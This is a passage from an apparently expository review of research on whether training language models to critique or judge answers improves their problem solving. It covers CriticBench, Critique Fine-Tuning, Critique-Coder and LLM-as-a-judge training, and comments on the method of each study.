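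Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer obvious faults. But they found no clear sign that the gap between models' ability to detect bad answers and their ability to critique them narrowed with size. A model can therefore get better at recognising bad answers without improving as much at explaining what is wrong with them.

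Critiques also gave the models only limited help in improving their own summaries. Large models revised better with a critique than without one, but only when the team selected the best of several critiques. With the same effort, sampling several revisions written without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well. Small models hardly improved either way.

### Do good solvers make good judges?

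Lin and colleagues used CriticBench, their collection of right and wrong answers, to compare how well models solve problems and how well they judge answers. They tested 17 models and published solving scores for 15 of them. They describe the relation between solving problems and finding wrong answers as linear. The correlation, calculated from their scores for prompts with worked examples, is 0.80. It falls to 0.67 without GPT-4, which was far ahead at both tasks, and rises to 0.88 without Phi-2, a small Microsoft model.

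Phi-2 solved 45.2% of the problems, more than LLaMA-2-13B-Chat (41.7%) or Vicuna-33B (42.3%). But its F1 for finding wrong answers was only 25.8, compared with 47.8 and 51.8 for the other two. Lin and colleagues suggest that its training on textbooks and exercises taught it to solve problems but not to criticise solutions. Phi-2 may also have approved most answers, since a critic that flags 17% of them as wrong at random would get the same F1.

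The models' critique scores were higher relative to their solving scores in mathematics and code, and lower in algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. Lin and colleagues attribute this to mathematics and code depending on logic and the algorithmic tasks on attention to detail. But critique was scored by F1, which rises when wrong answers are more common, and wrong answers were about twice as common in mathematics and code. The same pattern could therefore appear even if the models critiqued equally well in all these tasks.

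Lin and colleagues also checked whether each model succeeded at solving, judging and correcting on the same questions. Larger models were more consistent, but every model gave many correct verdicts on questions where it could neither solve the problem nor correct the given answer. They attribute this to knowledge that the model doesn't express when solving. Some of these verdicts must be luck, because a model that knows nothing about a question still has a roughly even chance of judging the answer correctly. Models also sometimes solved a problem and corrected the given answer, yet misjudged whether that answer was right, which is harder to attribute to ignorance.

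Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between models' rankings as writers and as judges on difficult technical requests, and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, whose requests are more open-ended. Including the pairs on which GPT-4o had contradicted itself lowered the correlations to 0.79 and 0.74, respectively.

Another of their results relies on human preferences rather than GPT-4o's. They tested how well 23 models judged pairs of responses from HelpSteer3 in which people had clearly preferred one, and compared the scores with the models' positions on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses. The correlation was 0.81. There were exceptions; for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked well above Qwen-2-72B on Chatbot Arena but scored lower as a judge (58.0 against 67.9).

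### Why a correlation between models is not transfer

Better models usually have more parameters and more training data, which help with both tasks. Let $a_i$ be the general ability of model $i$, and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be whatever is specific to solving and to judging. Its two scores are then

$$S_i = a_i + u_i, \qquad J_i = a_i + v_i$$

If general ability varies much more between models than $u_i$ and $v_i$ do, the correlation between $S$ and $J$ will be close to 1. But judge training that raises only $v_i$ will not change the solving score. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that a developer could raise a model's rank on their benchmark by training it as a judge, without improving its responses.

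CriticBench includes four models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions or hold conversations. Each row of the table shows one model before and after this training, which was not training in critique.

| Model | Problems solved, before → after | F1 for finding wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 31.7% → 34.2% | 41.3 → 42.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 39.4% → 41.7% | 32.5 → 47.8 |
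| LLaMA-2-70B | 55.5% → 51.5% | 52.5 → 59.9 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 58.4% → 60.0% | 64.0 → 53.7 |

The two scores moved in opposite directions for LLaMA-2-70B and Mixtral, the stronger models. Some of the changes in F1 may reflect only how readily a model objects. Even so, the close relation between the scores across different models clearly did not hold when a single model changed. To find out whether critique training improves problem solving, researchers have to train one copy of a model to critique and compare it with another copy trained on something else.

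### Critique Fine-Tuning

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, ran such an experiment with three 7-billion-parameter models. They took 50,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection gathered from educational websites, of which 65% are mathematics. Each came with an answer that another language model had extracted and polished, often wrongly. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and judged 56% of them correct. The models then learned to write the critique $c$ when given the question $x$ and the answer $y$:

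$$\max_\theta \; \log P_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

In the tests, the models received only a question and answered it without writing a critique. Other copies learned to imitate answers instead of to critique them. One training set used the original answers, another used answers that GPT-4o had approved, and a third used answers that GPT-4o had written. Each set had 50,000 examples. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

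| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Approved answers | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because GPT-4o wrote both sets of training data. Training on critiques gave higher scores for all three models, by 3.5, 11.8 and 6.7 points. Two of the six tests are small (the AIME test has only 30 questions), but critiques also raised scores by 7 to 26 points more on MATH, a much larger test. The team used 500 MATH questions to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep, so the absolute MATH scores may be slightly high.

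Critique training's advantage over imitation comes partly from avoiding the harm that imitation caused. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate GPT-4o's answers lowered its score from 85.4% to 77.4%, while training it to write critiques raised its score to 88.8%. The critique-trained model therefore led by 11.4 points but gained only 3.4 over the original model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's GSM8K score fell slightly with critique training, from 91.6% to 90.9%.

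Training on critiques also helped outside pure mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 31.0% to 39.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 39.3% to 47.5% on MMLU-Pro. Neither result comes with a comparison score for the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers, so the gains might have come from any good training data. WebInstruct also contains physics and chemistry questions, so these subjects were not entirely new to the model.

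### Do critiques only supply more worked reasoning?

GPT-4o has to redo at least part of a problem to check an answer, so its critique contains worked reasoning as well as a list of faults. A model trained on these critiques might learn to solve problems from the reasoning alone. Its input also includes another attempt at the problem, unlike the input of a model trained on answers.

Two results from Wang and colleagues count against the simplest forms of this explanation. Critiques tend to be longer than answers, so the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques about as short as ordinary answers. The model still scored 55.2%, well above the 50.4% it reached when trained on GPT-4o's answers. Adding 50,000 high-quality solutions from another dataset, AceMath, to the critiques lowered the score from 57.1% to 54.8%.

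A better teacher can't fully explain the improvement either. Training on critiques by GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, brought the score to 52.0%, slightly above the score from training on GPT-4o's answers. The critiques did not have to be very accurate, since about 20% of a sample of 50 by GPT-4o contained mistakes.

None of these results separates the effect of finding a fault from the effect of working through the correct solution. A fair control would keep the questions, flawed answers, teacher and amount of training text the same, and change only what the model learns to write. One copy of the model would learn GPT-4o's critiques. A second would learn corrected solutions that never mention the faults. If it solved problems as well as the first, the worked reasoning would explain the gain. A third would learn only to identify the error, and any improvement in its problem solving would come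 from practice at finding faults.

Researchers should also test how well each copy judges new answers. Wang and colleagues found that their trained models consistently did worse when they critiqued and revised their own answers than when they answered directly, because they missed real errors and criticized correct solutions. The models had become better at solving problems without becoming reliable critics of their own work, which makes it less certain that critique skill is what transferred.

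### Critique-Coder

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in *Critique-Coder*, so their models did not learn from a teacher's reasoning. The models wrote their own critiques and received a reward of 1 if the final verdict on a program was right and 0 if it was wrong. The programs came from a model that solved 32% of the training problems, compared with 44% for Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two models they trained. Qwen3-4B therefore had no stronger model's programs to imitate either. The labels were approximate, because the team counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests.

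The training set had 23,069 programming problems. In the main version, 20% of them (about 4,600) became critique tasks. The model was trained to solve the rest, with a reward for the share of tests its program passed. The control model was trained to solve all of the problems. This is a strong comparison because the critique tasks replaced other training instead of adding to it.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The code average covers five scores, including LiveCodeBench. The last column is the average of four logic tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, such as zebra puzzles, where the solver works out an arrangement from a list of clues.

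| Training of Qwen3-4B | Code average | LiveCodeBench | Logic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 54.2% | 46.7% |
| Solving only | 45.7% | 56.6% | 48.8% |
| 20% critique | 47.2% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| 50% critique | 46.2% | 56.0% | – |
| 100% critique | 44.5% | 56.6% | – |

Ruan and colleagues emphasise a 6.1-point gain on logic tasks over the untrained model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems gained 2.1 points, so the critique tasks account for about 4.0. Adding them improved on ordinary training by 3.5 to 4.5 points in each of the four logic tasks. But each task has at most 200 questions, and the benchmark has 19 other tasks, so the result needs confirmation on a larger set. On code, critique tasks added 1.5 points to the 4-billion-parameter model's average and 1.7 to the 8-billion-parameter model's.

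The bottom row of the table is the most direct test of transfer from critiquing to solving, since that model never practised solving during this training. Its code average was 0.3 points below the untrained model's, and Ruan and colleagues conclude that critique tasks can supplement ordinary training but not replace it. But on LiveCodeBench it gained 2.4 points, exactly as much as the model trained only on solving, though the team also used LiveCodeBench to choose among checkpoints, which could have favoured that score. Most of the critique-only model's losses came from the hard part of BigCodeBench, where it solved about five fewer of 148 problems. A result for this model on the logic tasks would help to settle whether critique training has a benefit of its own.

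Longer reasoning may explain part of the benefit. The model trained with 20% critique tasks reasoned longer on LiveCodeBench than the model trained only on solving. When the team later forced the critique-trained model to reason even longer, its score rose from 59.0% to 62.0%, a gain about as large as the 2.4-point gap between the two models. A comparison with equal limits on reasoning would show how much of that gap remains. The longer reasoning could itself come from a learned habit of checking, but researchers could then try to produce it more simply, for example with a prompt.

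Like the models trained by Wang and colleagues, this model did not become a useful critic of its own finished work. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten programs for each problem and critique each program 64 times. Choosing the program with the most favourable verdicts did not improve the score. They suggest that the training improved the model's checking while it reasons, and that it struggles to judge a finished program without the reasoning behind it.

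### Judging as a general ability

A judge may also need to keep its other skills. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 20,000 examples for imitation and 20,000 pairs for DPO. Their judge scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the Qwen developers' general-purpose version. On seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and conversation, the judge averaged 83.4 and the Instruct version 83.1.

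Yu and colleagues conclude that judge training improved the model's general abilities and its problem solving, but the separate scores give little support for this. The judge scored 3.0 and 1.1 points higher on two Chinese knowledge exams, the same on BBH (a set of reasoning tasks), and lower on school mathematics (91.4% against 92.2%). Its overall lead comes entirely from the knowledge exams, which test the kind of knowledge a model gains mostly from its original training.

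The comparison also has the wrong starting point. The team trained the judge from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, before any instruction training, but did not include that version in the table. About a fifth of the training data was general conversation, added so that the model would not lose its other skills. A control trained only on those conversations would show what the judging examples contributed. Without it, the experiment shows only that a model can become a strong judge while remaining about as capable as an ordinary assistant. That is still useful, since Skywork-Critic-70B, a larger judge, averaged only 77.8 on the same tests.

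### From better solving to better judging

Training a model to solve problems could also improve its judging. Among the results described earlier, the best evidence comes from Su and colleagues, whose reasoning model judged mathematics pairs far better than an ordinary model before either had any judge training. The two models differed in more than their reasoning training, so that training may not explain the whole gap. Better solving also doesn't always come with better judging. Phi-2 solved problems well but judged poorly, and instruction training slightly improved Mixtral's solving while its critique score fell.

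A good solver can also reach the right verdict by comparing the solution's final answer with its own, without being able to find faults in someone else's reasoning. To separate these abilities, researchers could give the judge the correct answer and ask it to find the first wrong step in each solution. If training in problem solving still raised the judge's score, it would have improved the judge's ability to follow and check an argument, not only its ability to get the right answer.
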